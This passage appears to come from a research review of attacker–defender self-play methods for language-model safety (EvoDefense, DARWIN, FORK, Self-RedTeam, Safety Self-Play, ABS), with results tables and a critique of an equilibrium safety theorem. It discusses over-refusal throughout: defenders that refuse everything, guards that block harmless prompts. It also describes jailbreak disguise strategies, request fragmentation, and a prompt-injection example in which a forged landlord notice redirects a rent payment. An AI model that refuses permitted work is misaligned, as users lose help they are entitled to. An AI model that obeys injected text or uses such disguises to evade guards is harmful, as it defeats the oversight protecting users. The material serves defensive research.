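During training, the system saves every attempt in a defence library, along with the request, the defence prompt, the reply, the score and a note on what to improve. The library files entries under a hash of the request, a code computed from its exact text. This groups attempts at the same request so that the system can compare them. The library cannot look up similar cases, because changing one word of a request changes its hash.

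The comparison produces preference pairs, each made of a better and a worse defence prompt for the same request. The better prompt must score above 8.5, the worse one below 8.5, and the gap must exceed 1.0. If the guard's three attempts at a request score 6.0, 8.0 and 9.0, the third forms a pair with the first but not with the second, because a gap of exactly 1.0 is too small to show reliably which prompt was better. An attempt that scores exactly 8.5 ends the loop but cannot be part of a pair.

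Once 20 samples have accumulated, the guard trains on them with an algorithm called ORPO. Write $p^+$ for the better prompt and $p^-$ for the worse one. The odds of a prompt are the probability that the guard writes it divided by the probability that it does not. The guard minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(p^+)}{\mathrm{odds}(p^-)}\right)$$

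The first term is ordinary supervised training, which makes the better prompt more likely. The second penalises the guard for leaving the worse prompt nearly as likely as the better one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The function $\sigma$ turns an odds ratio of $r$ into $r/(1+r)$. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.69 when both prompts have equal odds and 0.11 when the better prompt's odds are nine times higher.

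After training, Li and colleagues freeze the guard and close the library. The guard can still learn from failed attempts at the current request, but it cannot consult earlier ones, so the stored cases affect later requests only through the weights. (Other defences consult their memories while in use, and some carry them over between targets.)

The attacker's side of this game is limited, although Li and colleagues describe attacks and defences as evolving together. They generated the training attacks by running two existing programs, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, on 80 HarmBench requests against a single model, Qwen-7B-chat. They tested the guard in two ways. In the transfer test, they used five programs to generate attacks against the undefended model and replayed them against the defended one. In the adaptive test, AutoDAN-Turbo attacked the defended model directly and could revise its approach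 up to 20 times. The table gives results for Qwen-7B-chat, and its last column shows the share of harmless instructions on which a judging model preferred the reply to that of an older reference model.

| Defence | Attack success, replayed (range over five programs) | Attack success, adaptive | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7–59.1% | 30.5% | 79.8% |
| SmoothLLM (random changes to the prompt) | 28.4–49.4% | 26.3% | 39.8% |
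| Semantic Smooth (changes that keep the meaning) | 6.9–19.4% | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| IBProtector (keeps only essential parts of the prompt) | 23.8–40.6% | 29.7% | 62.9% |
| EvoDefense | 0.6–8.1% | 6.3% | 78.0% |

The adaptive test matters because Semantic Smooth looks strong against replayed attacks but is no better than having no defence once the attacker can respond. EvoDefense held up, although the adaptive attacker was one of the two programs that had supplied its training examples. On three other open models, adaptive attacks against EvoDefense succeeded 5.6 to 11.3% of the time. Its advantage also depends on the target model. On Gemini 3 Flash, it cut the success rate of replayed AutoDAN-Turbo attacks from 29.4% to 8.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted nearly all attacks without a defence, and IBProtector did slightly better than EvoDefense on that model.

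In those results, the guard could use only one defence prompt per request. Allowing a second prompt cut the success of PAIR, one of the replayed attacks, on Qwen-7B-chat from 8.1% to 2.8%, and further prompts helped little. After Li and colleagues added attacks from a program called TAP to the guard's training examples, TAP's success on Gemini 3 Flash fell from 10.3% to 3.1%. PAIR's fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, although the guard had not trained on PAIR. In both programs, an attacking model refines its prompt after each reply, so this is evidence that the guard generalises to a similar attack, but not that it generalises to new kinds.

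### The weights of a guard model

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to directly update the weights of DARWIN-Guard, a classifier that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. The target model behind the classifier stays unchanged. EvoDefense's guard, by contrast, writes instructions for another model.

The opponent, DARWIN-Attack, improves by expanding a pool of written strategies for disguising a request, while its weights stay fixed. The pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies during the game. Some come from public sources, and the attacker creates others by combining or altering existing strategies, or by revising one after a refusal. A new strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from existing ones and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small test model.

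The attacker can apply up to three strategies to the same request, one on top of another. To choose the next one, it keeps a table $T$ in which $T(i,j)$ is the preference for trying strategy $j$ after strategy $i$ has failed. After each attempt it updates the entry:

$$T_{\text{new}}(i,j) = (1-\alpha)\,T(i,j) + \alpha\,(r + \gamma\, m_j)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $m_j$ is the largest entry in row $j$ of the table, $\alpha = 0.1$ sets the speed of learning, and $\gamma = 0.5$ gives some credit to strategies that lead to promising ones. The attacker then rescales the row to sum to 1. With 200 strategies, every entry starts at 0.005. One success raises the entry to 0.105, or 0.095 after rescaling, so the attacker becomes 19 times as likely to repeat that combination. A failure lowers the entry by only about 5%. The attacker therefore quickly favors combinations that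 work against a particular filter but is slow to give up on the rest.

Qwen3Guard, the guard model from which DARWIN-Guard starts, flags 98.2% of undisguised HarmBench prompts, but DARWIN-Attack got 99.7% of HarmBench requests past it when given 60 queries per request. RvB's first filter had the same gap between undisguised and disguised prompts.

#### Disguising harmless prompts as well

If unusual formatting appears only in the attacks a guard model is trained on, the model can learn to treat that formatting as a sign of harm. It would then block a harmless question written as pseudocode or as part of a story. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues also disguise harmless prompts with the strategies used in the attacks.

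A training round uses 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts. DARWIN-Attack makes up to 20 attempts to disguise each one, and stops as soon as the current guard misjudges it. For a harmful prompt this means that the guard calls it safe, and for a harmless prompt that the guard calls it unsafe. Another model discards any disguise that has changed the task or made a harmless request harmful. Each remaining prompt keeps the label of its original, whatever the guard said. The guard trains on the disguised prompts together with the originals, 500 examples in all, and minimises

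$$\mathrm{CE}(G(\tilde{x}), y) + \mathrm{CE}(G(x), y)$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ its disguised version, $y$ the correct label and $\mathrm{CE}$ the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the guard puts less probability on that label. The second term keeps the guard from forgetting how to judge plain prompts. After 20 rounds it has trained on 10,000 examples, nine-tenths of them harmless.

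An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, supports the design. The full guard passed 80.0% of the harmless prompts in JBB-Behaviors, many of which sound dangerous. When trained without disguised harmless prompts, it passed 59.0%, and when trained with no harmless prompts at all, it passed 25.0%. The pass rate also fell on ordinary questions, from 98.8% to 81.5% and then to 58.2% on PIQA, a quiz about everyday physical tasks. Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full guard did, so a developer who measured only how many harmful prompts were caught would have preferred them.

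#### What the moving opponent adds

The main measure of security is unsafe recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, averaged over nine benchmarks. DARWIN-Guard reached 95.0%. YuFeng-XGuard was the best rival at 89.0%, followed by Nemotron Guard at 81.8% and Llama Guard 3 at 69.5%. YuFeng-XGuard was ahead by two points on one benchmark, S-Eval. DARWIN-Guard allowed nearly all the prompts in six standard sets of easy, harmless questions. On the harder JBB-Behaviors set, it blocked one harmless prompt in five, while YuFeng-XGuard blocked two in five.

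Qi and colleagues also trained the guard against weaker versions of the opponent, with the same budget and number of examples.

| Training | Average unsafe recall |
|---|---|
| Starting point (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| A fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Fresh attacks from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Fresh attacks from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| A growing pool, without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
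| The full game | 95.0% |

Nearly half of the improvement came from training on a fixed set of attacks, without a game. Generating fresh attacks from the full pool of 200 strategies added about three points, and playing the full game added another 2.5. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiments, guards also learned less from frozen attackers than from adapting ones, so it is credible that adaptation helps, but an attacker with a large fixed pool of strategies already provides most of the benefit.

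All of these percentages come from fixed prompts, and neither RvB's results nor Qwen3Guard's suggest that such prompts are a good guide to a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues ran a more demanding test, disguising 100 held-out requests with whole families of strategies that neither side had met during the game. These attacks got past an early version of the guard 54% of the time and the final version 26% of the time. They got past a guard trained against a fixed pool of 50 strategies 49% of the time at the end of its training. The attacks in this test did not adapt to the guard. In the matches where they did, later guards resisted earlier attackers better, while a more developed attacker succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from an earlier stage.

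### What a refusal gives away

A filter that protects an AI agent checks each action the agent proposes before its tools carry it out. If the filter simply blocks an action, it can ruin a legitimate task. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces a €100 increase, but an attacker has added an instruction to pay the rent into a different account. The agent proposes a payment with the new amount and the new recipient, and the filter blocks it.

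If the guard replies only that the request cannot go ahead, the attack fails, but the agent also abandons the rent increase. If the guard explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record, and the attacker, who can read the same message, forges one. A safer reply is that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker learns no condition it could fake.

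The attacker in FORK sees the agent's completed actions, tool results and every refusal. It can rewrite both the user's message and the tool results before they reach the agent. The guard's advantage is a protected copy of the user's original request. Only that request and the operator's settings can authorise an action with new consequences, and everything else counts as information, even if it looks official.

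#### Two skill libraries that take turns

The guard is a language model with a fixed prompt, which contains the authorisation rule and basic limits on what a refusal may reveal. The game adds a library of short written skills. Each decision skill gives a verdict for one kind of case and lists the exceptions. Disclosure skills describe what a refusal should include and leave out. The guard must decide before it writes the message, so that the disclosure skills cannot change the verdict.

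Under one learned decision skill, the guard must keep rejecting an outcome when the request is reworded, split into pieces or routed through another tool. A disclosure skill covers confidential lists, such as the approved destinations for a payment. The guard may tell the user that the requested destination is not approved, but it may not confirm or deny other candidates, because enough denials would reveal the list.

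The attacker has its own skill library, and both libraries start empty. Training uses 65 pairs of goals. Each pair has one harmful and one legitimate goal, set in the same environment with the same tools. Like DARWIN's disguised harmless prompts, this pairing keeps the guard from telling the two goals apart by the kind of action involved. The attacker makes five successive attempts at each harmful goal, and before each new attempt it reads a summary of the earlier ones, including refusals. A program checks the environment's state to determine whether the harm or the legitimate task took effect.

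After these attempts, one language model compares successes with failures and drafts lessons, and another merges them into the library of the side whose turn it is. The attacker's lessons may draw only on what a real attacker could see. The guard's lessons draw on the full record, so they can include the bad decision or overly revealing message that led to a breach. The sides start from untrained versions, A0 and D0, and alternate until each has had four updates, which produce attackers A1, A3, A5 and A7 and guards D2, D4, D6 and D8.

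#### The matrix of old and new versions

A guard that trains only against the latest attacker may forget how to stop an earlier one. Man and colleagues therefore keep every version and record the results in a matrix $M$, where $M_{ij}$ is the share of harmful goals that attacker $i$ achieves against guard $j$. They pick training opponents by solving

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{y}\ x^{\top} M y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are probabilities over the attacker and guard versions. This is the randomised choice from the example of the filter with two holes, applied to whole players.

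Suppose an old attacker succeeds 20% of the time against guard G and 50% against guard H, while a new attacker succeeds 40% of the time against G and 10% against H. Testing against only the new attacker would strongly favor H, even though the old attacker beats H half the time. The solution gives each attacker a probability of one half. Each guard loses 30% of the time against that mixture, so a guard in training has to improve against both attackers to do better. FORK also gives every version a small extra chance of selection so that none drops out of training.

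In the actual matrix, the average attack success rate over all attackers fell from 51.0% for D0 to 36.5% for D2 and 32.7% for D4. The last two guard updates did not lower it further, and Man and colleagues deployed D4, which also had the lowest worst-case rate, 35.9%. A5 did best against D0, D2 and D4, but A3 did best against D6 and A7 against D8, which supports keeping the old versions. But the differences are small. Each new attacker beat the current guard in only one to three more of the 65 pairs than its predecessor had, and these results come from the training pairs.

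#### How much came from learning?

For the main test, Man and colleagues took 677 scenarios from published benchmarks and replaced the original attacks with an attacker that adapts to every refusal. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts worked. In the 474 scenarios with a legitimate user, attacks succeeded against three unguarded agents 78.4% of the time on average. FORK, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard, reduced this to 14.1%, while TS-Guard, the strongest of three existing guards, reduced it to 55.0%. When no attacker was present, FORK lowered the agents' task success by only half a point. On MT-AgentRisk, whose tasks and environments were not used in training, FORK cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 70.6% to 9.1%.

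An ablation with weaker models (Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent and Qwen3-32B as the guard) separates the effect of learning from the effect of the fixed prompt.

| Guard | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| No learned skills, fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| No learned skills, explained refusal | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
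| Attacker could not read refusals in training | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% |
| Attacker did not learn in training | 35.8% | 64.2% | 74.0% |
| Training against the latest opponent only | 36.2% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| Full FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The hand-written prompt and the protected copy of the request provided almost all of the security before any learning, cutting attack success from 95.0% to 30.3%. Attack success was slightly higher after the full game, but the agent completed about ten percentage points more of its tasks under attack than with a fixed refusal. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard, this gain was larger and came from the learned messages. The agent completed 60.1% of its tasks under attack with learned decisions and a fixed refusal, and 86.1% when learned messages were added, while attack success stayed at about 22%.

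The table also supports the worry about explanations, since explaining refusals without learned skills raised attack success by nine points. Man and colleagues compare this with a rise of only 1.5 points on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose attacker never reads the refusals. But the AgentDojo rate started at 1.2%, so it more than doubled, which weakens the comparison. Better evidence is that a guard trained against an attacker that could not read refusals during training was as easy to attack as one with explained refusals and no learned skills. Man and colleagues trained each variant only once, so the gaps of about five points for the other two controls may be partly due to chance.

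The protected request is a strong assumption, and it does not help when the user is the attacker. In the 203 scenarios where the user attacks, the guard can rely only on the operator's settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FORK still reduced attack success in these scenarios from an average of 62.5% to 27.5%. That remaining rate is about twice the rate when a legitimate user's request was available.

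## What does an equilibrium between attacker and defender guarantee?

Liu and colleagues use an equilibrium to support a claim about safety, whereas Man and colleagues used one to choose training opponents. Liu and colleagues argue that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender will answer every possible prompt safely. They published this theorem in June 2025 with their self-play method, Self-RedTeam, and revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The proof is short and mostly sound, but a defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, and the models they trained are far from the equilibrium it describes.

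### One model in both roles

Each game starts from a seed, a plain prompt from the public WildJailbreak collection. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and half are harmless requests with a similar form. One harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart is a request for one that reads public government files. For half of the seeds, the model first acts as attacker and rewrites the prompt. It should make a harmful request harder to recognise, or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing whether the request is actually harmful. The same model, under different instructions, then answers the rewritten prompt as defender. The other seeds go to the defender unchanged, so the defender receives plain and disguised versions of both kinds in equal numbers.

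The attacker and defender each reason privately before they move. The defender sees only the finished prompt, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it. The referee also ignores the private reasoning.

The referee is WildGuard, a classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains one amount for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the exact negative. If both amounts are 1, the defender's reward is:

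| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The rewards also include two terms that are not zero-sum. Both roles get a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker gets another if its rewritten prompt has the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed prompt. Without the second bonus, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful requests, and the defender would see too few harmless ones.

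After each batch of games, an algorithm called REINFORCE++ updates the weights. It gives each token an advantage $A$, a score that depends on the role's reward, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The algorithm then normalises the advantages separately for each role $P$:

$$\hat{A}_P = \frac{A_P - \mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\sigma_P$ are the mean and standard deviation of that role's advantages in the batch. Text with a positive result becomes more likely, and text with a negative result becomes less likely.

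Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to normalise each role's rewards separately, and a simplified example suggests why. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the defender wins nine games out of ten. If the algorithm normalised both roles together, the attacker's one success would count +1 and each of its nine failures −1, so the failures would dominate what it learns. With separate normalisation, the success counts +3 and each failure about −0.33, so the success carries as much weight as the nine failures combined.

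In the full method, each update also includes supervised training on the original model's answers to harmless prompts. This preserves the trained model's conversational ability, which otherwise suffers.

### Why an equilibrium defender is safe

The theorem uses a simpler reward $r$. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt. The defender tries to raise the average reward and the attacker tries to lower it. If the attacker $A^*$ and defender $D^*$ are in a Nash equilibrium, then for every prompt $x$

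$$r(x, D^*(x)) \ge 0$$

which means that the response is safe. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt $x_0$ unsafely.
2. An attacker that sent only $x_0$ would push the average reward down to −1, the lowest possible value.
3. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, or it would gain by switching. The average reward at the equilibrium is therefore −1.
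4. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against the same attacker.
5. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium after all.

The second step extends the result to prompts that the attacker could send but never does at equilibrium.

However, the proof treats each prompt as having a single response, whereas language models usually sample from many. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Let $p$ be the probability of an unsafe response and $m$ the highest reward that a safe response to that prompt can earn. The argument then requires $-p + (1-p)m \ge 0$, or

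$$p \le \frac{m}{1+m}$$

If no safe response scores better than a refusal, $m$ and $p$ are both 0 and the guarantee holds in full. But for a question about medicine doses, a careful answer might score 1. An equilibrium defender could then give a dangerous answer up to half the time, because the careful answers would offset the dangerous ones in the average score.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker has to stay faithful to its seed. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the extra reward terms as limits on which policies each player may use, and accept that the guarantee then covers only the permitted attackers. They also forbid the defender to refuse harmless prompts. This rules out a defender that refuses everything, which step 4 relies on, so the theorem does not quite apply unchanged, although they state that it does. A defender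 that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones could take its place. But assuming that such a defender is available means assuming that the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which the training is supposed to teach it.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, gives no reason to expect that training will reach one. The guarantee also does not cover harms that the referee misses, because "unsafe" means whatever the referee labels unsafe. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the method's creators, describes the game more cautiously as a step toward a provably safe model.

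### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

The proof depends on refusal being a safe option, and this also creates a problem. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that a defender that refuses everything can itself be part of an equilibrium. The condition is that the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe answer scores better than a refusal. The attacker then cannot push the reward below 0, because refusals always score 0. The defender cannot raise it above 0 either, because these prompts offer nothing to gain. (They also object to the shared weights, which is a separate issue.)

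Suppose an unsafe response scores −1, a refusal 0 and safe help +1. If every prompt is harmful, a defender that always refuses scores 0, and so does an ideal defender, which refuses harmful prompts and helps with everything else. Training therefore does not favor the ideal one. If half the prompts are harmless, the defender that always refuses still averages 0, while the ideal one scores +1 on the harmless prompts and averages 0.5.

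An attacker that minimises the defender's reward will not send harmless prompts unless the game's designer requires them, because an ideal defender gains a point from each one. Without that requirement, the attacker sends only harmful prompts at any equilibrium with an ideal defender, and the defender earns the same reward as one that refuses everything.

Two of Self-RedTeam's creators, Liu and Jaques, later accepted this point in *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with some of their critics. The paper proves that always refusing is optimal when safety is the only objective. It proposes treating safety as a requirement instead, and choosing, from all defenders that never fail against an attack, the one that is most helpful in the worst harmless case.

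The objection applies to the theorem but much less to Self-RedTeam's training, where the defender loses reward when it refuses a harmless prompt, as Jaques also points out. With both reward amounts set to 1 and half the prompts harmless, a defender that always refuses scores 2 on each harmful prompt and 0 on each harmless one, averaging 1, while an ideal defender averages 2. The attacker cannot remove this difference by avoiding harmless prompts, because a quarter of the defender's prompts are harmless seeds that the attacker never touches. As long as the referee labels these seeds correctly, a defender that always refuses can do better by answering them, so it is not in equilibrium.

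This reward does not ensure useful answers, though, because any harmless response that is not a refusal earns full marks on a harmless prompt. In their own co-training, Bullwinkel and colleagues also score how relevant and detailed such answers are. The penalty does not always prevent excessive refusals either. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 98.4% before training. Private reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding the supervised examples raised it to 93.6%.

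La Malfa and colleagues retested Self-RedTeam on three Qwen models and found that the models were far from refusing every request. The models' answer rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had reported slight increases on the same benchmark.

The theorem also covers only one prompt and one response. An attacker can split a harmful request into fragments that are each harmless alone, and some of these fragments will also appear in honest conversations. A defender that sees only the current fragment must either refuse it even in honest conversations or risk completing the attack. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues prove that remembering a fixed number of recent prompts does not solve this in general, because the revealing fragment may have come earlier. Under certain assumptions, a defender can be both safe and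 helpful if it keeps a running record of whatever matters for safety, but an exact record may have to distinguish exponentially many situations.

### How far training gets

Liu and colleagues trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model previously modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The table shows results before and after training. The first two columns use fixed prompts from WildJailbreak. X-Teaming is an attack program that spreads a harmful request over several turns and adapts to the replies.

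| Model | Harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts answered | X-Teaming success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 76% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | not reported |

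The gains are real but smaller than suggested by the paper's abstract, which reports safety improvements of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. That figure matches Llama's result on the undisguised harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, where the share of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised prompts are harder to defend against. In their own test on WildJailbreak, La Malfa and colleagues found a smaller benefit than Liu and colleagues had, with the 14B model's share of harmful answers falling from 84.5% to 66.1%.

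These failure rates also show that training did not reach the theorem's equilibrium, where the attacker would already be exploiting any prompt that could beat the defender. Late in training, the defender gave harmless responses in nearly 100% of games. Outside the game, however, the attack program PAIR still succeeded against the 14B model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%, so the attacker used in training was not the strongest possible.

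#### Comparison with fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues found that co-training did make the attacks more diverse in meaning, by 17.8% compared with those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They measured diversity with SBERT, a model that represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The difference is clearer in the tactics each attacker used. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker with a fixed opponent used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed story or setting, for 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic, softening the wording, accounted for 29.8%. For a distribution with entropy $H$, $2^H$ is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. This number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the fixed opponent. The fixed defender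 put no pressure on the attacker to change tactics. But self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, so a changing opponent is not enough by itself to make attacks diverse.

It is less certain whether this variety produces a better defender. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of prompts, using the supervised examples in both. With Qwen2.5-14B, disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed prompts. With the 7B model, the rates were 48.9% and 56.6%, but training on fixed prompts did slightly better on two other sets of disguised prompts.

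Self-play also had advantages unrelated to adaptation. It produced 50% more training examples, and the fixed set seems to have contained only plain prompts, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on disguised prompts. A fairer control would train the defender on disguised prompts from a frozen attacker, as Qi and colleagues did with their guard model.

### Replaying past failures

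Safety Self-Play, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, introduced in January 2026, also uses one model for both roles. Its reward is much more vulnerable to the always-refuse objection. A judging model gives each response a score $s$ from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful goal. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-s}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{att}} = 1 - r_{\text{def}}$$

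All 5,000 training goals are harmful, so a defender that always refuses earns the maximum reward against any attacker. The reward gives the model no incentive to answer harmless questions.

The method's main addition is a memory of failures, which serves the same purpose as FORK's store of old attackers. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the system stores the goal that it failed to achieve. If the defender's reward is below 0.5, the system stores the jailbreak that beat it. The two kinds go into separate pools, and the system chooses which items to replay by computing a priority for each:

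$$(1-\bar{r}_i) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the reward from the latest attempt at item $i$, $n_i$ is how many times the system has replayed it, and $N$ is the number of items in the pool. The first term raises the priority of difficult items, and the second raises the priority of items the system has rarely replayed. In a pool of 80, a jailbreak that left the defender with a reward of 0.25 and has never been replayed has a priority of about 3.7. One that still beats the defender completely after eight replays has a priority of about 2.0, so the system replays the first jailbreak before the second. After each replay, the system updates the reward and removes the item if the reward has reached the threshold. Both pools levelled off at about 80 items.

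Without the memory, the two rewards swung around 0.5. This is far from equilibrium, since the defender could have earned 1 in every game by refusing. With the memory, both rewards tended to rise. The two rewards in a single game always add up to 1, so the joint increase must come from replayed cases, where the system can score the two roles on different material. The increase is evidence that the model solved its stored failures, but not that it came closer to an equilibrium.

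The trained models nonetheless resisted attacks well. Wang and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak. The attacks succeeded 32% to 96% of the time without a defence, and 1.3% to 8.8% of the time after training. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the memory raised the success rates from 1.3–3.0% to 4.3–5.8%, and choosing stored cases at random instead of by priority raised them to 3.5–4.8%. But on Mistral's model, random choice did slightly better than choosing by priority against three of the six attacks.

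These rates cannot be compared with Self-RedTeam's, although they look much better. The two groups used different judges, and their baselines differ widely. Wang and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded against the undefended Qwen2.5-7B 80.4% of the time, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 30.5% for the same model and attack.

Safety Self-Play did not produce a model that refuses everything, even though its reward would have allowed it. On OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that models often reject, the trained models refused about a quarter. Four other defences refused 28% to 36%. Wang and colleagues do not give a rate for the untrained models, so it is unclear how many of these refusals the training caused. The models probably kept much of their helpfulness because they started with it and trained for only three iterations. They lost some general ability. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU,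 a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 84.5% to 75.3%.

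## Should the attacker and defender share weights and opposite rewards?

Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play both train one model to play both roles, and both give the attacker and defender opposite rewards, apart from small bonuses. A method can make either of these choices without the other. Papers on newer methods that drop one or both report better defenders, but each method also changes other parts of the training.

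### How one role's update can disturb the other

La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles' updates interfere when they act on the same weights. The argument concerns gradients. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the objective fastest. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $x$ the attacker's prompt, $y$ the defender's response and $r$ the defender's reward, so that the attacker's reward is $-r$. Adding the two roles' gradients gives

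$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\left(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

If the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive, so the first term makes the response more likely and the second makes the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, both effects reverse. La Malfa and colleagues expect the two terms to conflict because they update the same weights, leaving the model mediocre in both roles.

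The formula needs a condition that they do not spell out. A change to $\theta$ alters the prompts as well as the responses, so the full gradient of the defender's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\left(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

The attacker's full gradient is the negative of the defender's, so the two would cancel and the model would learn nothing. The combined gradient above is correct only if we compute each role's gradient through its own tokens alone and treat the other role's text as fixed. Liu and colleagues meet this condition in Self-RedTeam by computing each role's loss from that role's own tokens.

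Under the same condition, the interference can be written down. Call the defender's part of the gradient $g_D$ and the attacker's part $g_A$. A defender update of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's average reward by approximately

$$\eta\left(g_A\cdot g_D-\lVert g_D\rVert^2\right)$$

Only the first term comes from sharing weights. The second is the ordinary effect of a better defence and would also appear with two separate models. Suppose $\lVert g_D\rVert^2$ is 4 and $g_A\cdot g_D$ is −1. The attacker's reward then falls by $5\eta$, and a fifth of that fall comes from worse attacks. A developer watching the attack success rate would mistake that fifth for progress in defence. La Malfa and colleagues call the end point of this process self-consistency, where the model writes attacks that it can already answer.

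The product $g_A\cdot g_D$ could also be close to zero, or positive, in which case a defender update would strengthen the attacks. La Malfa and colleagues do not measure it. They point out that the shared model learns to avoid prompts it already defends against, but a separate attacker would also drop attacks that fail. The derivation shows that sharing weights can cause interference, but not how much.

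Giving the model separate instructions for attack and defence might keep the interference small. Self-RedTeam does this, but La Malfa and colleagues leave the instructions out of their notation for simplicity. In a lookup table with a separate row for every context, the two instructions would lead to different rows, so $g_A\cdot g_D$ would be zero and sharing would do no harm. A neural network uses the same weights for both instructions, so some interference is likely, but its size depends on how differently the network processes them. Self-RedTeam's defender improved while its attacker kept using a variety of tactics, so the instructions must separate the roles to some degree.

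Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to sharing for a different reason. They argue that a model which can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" is too strong, because writing a deceptive request is a different skill from fulfilling one. But a developer who releases a shared model also releases its attack skills, which a user might be able to invoke by copying the attacker's instruction. With separate weights, the developer can keep the attacker private.

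### A small adapter for each role

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the base model and trains one adapter for the attacker and another for the defender. The adapters use a technique called LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W+UV$$

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in $U$, which equals the number of rows in $V$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Because the two roles now train different weights, a defender update cannot change how the attacker writes. The attacker still affects the defender, but only through the prompts it sends. ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's instructions, referee and opposite rewards.

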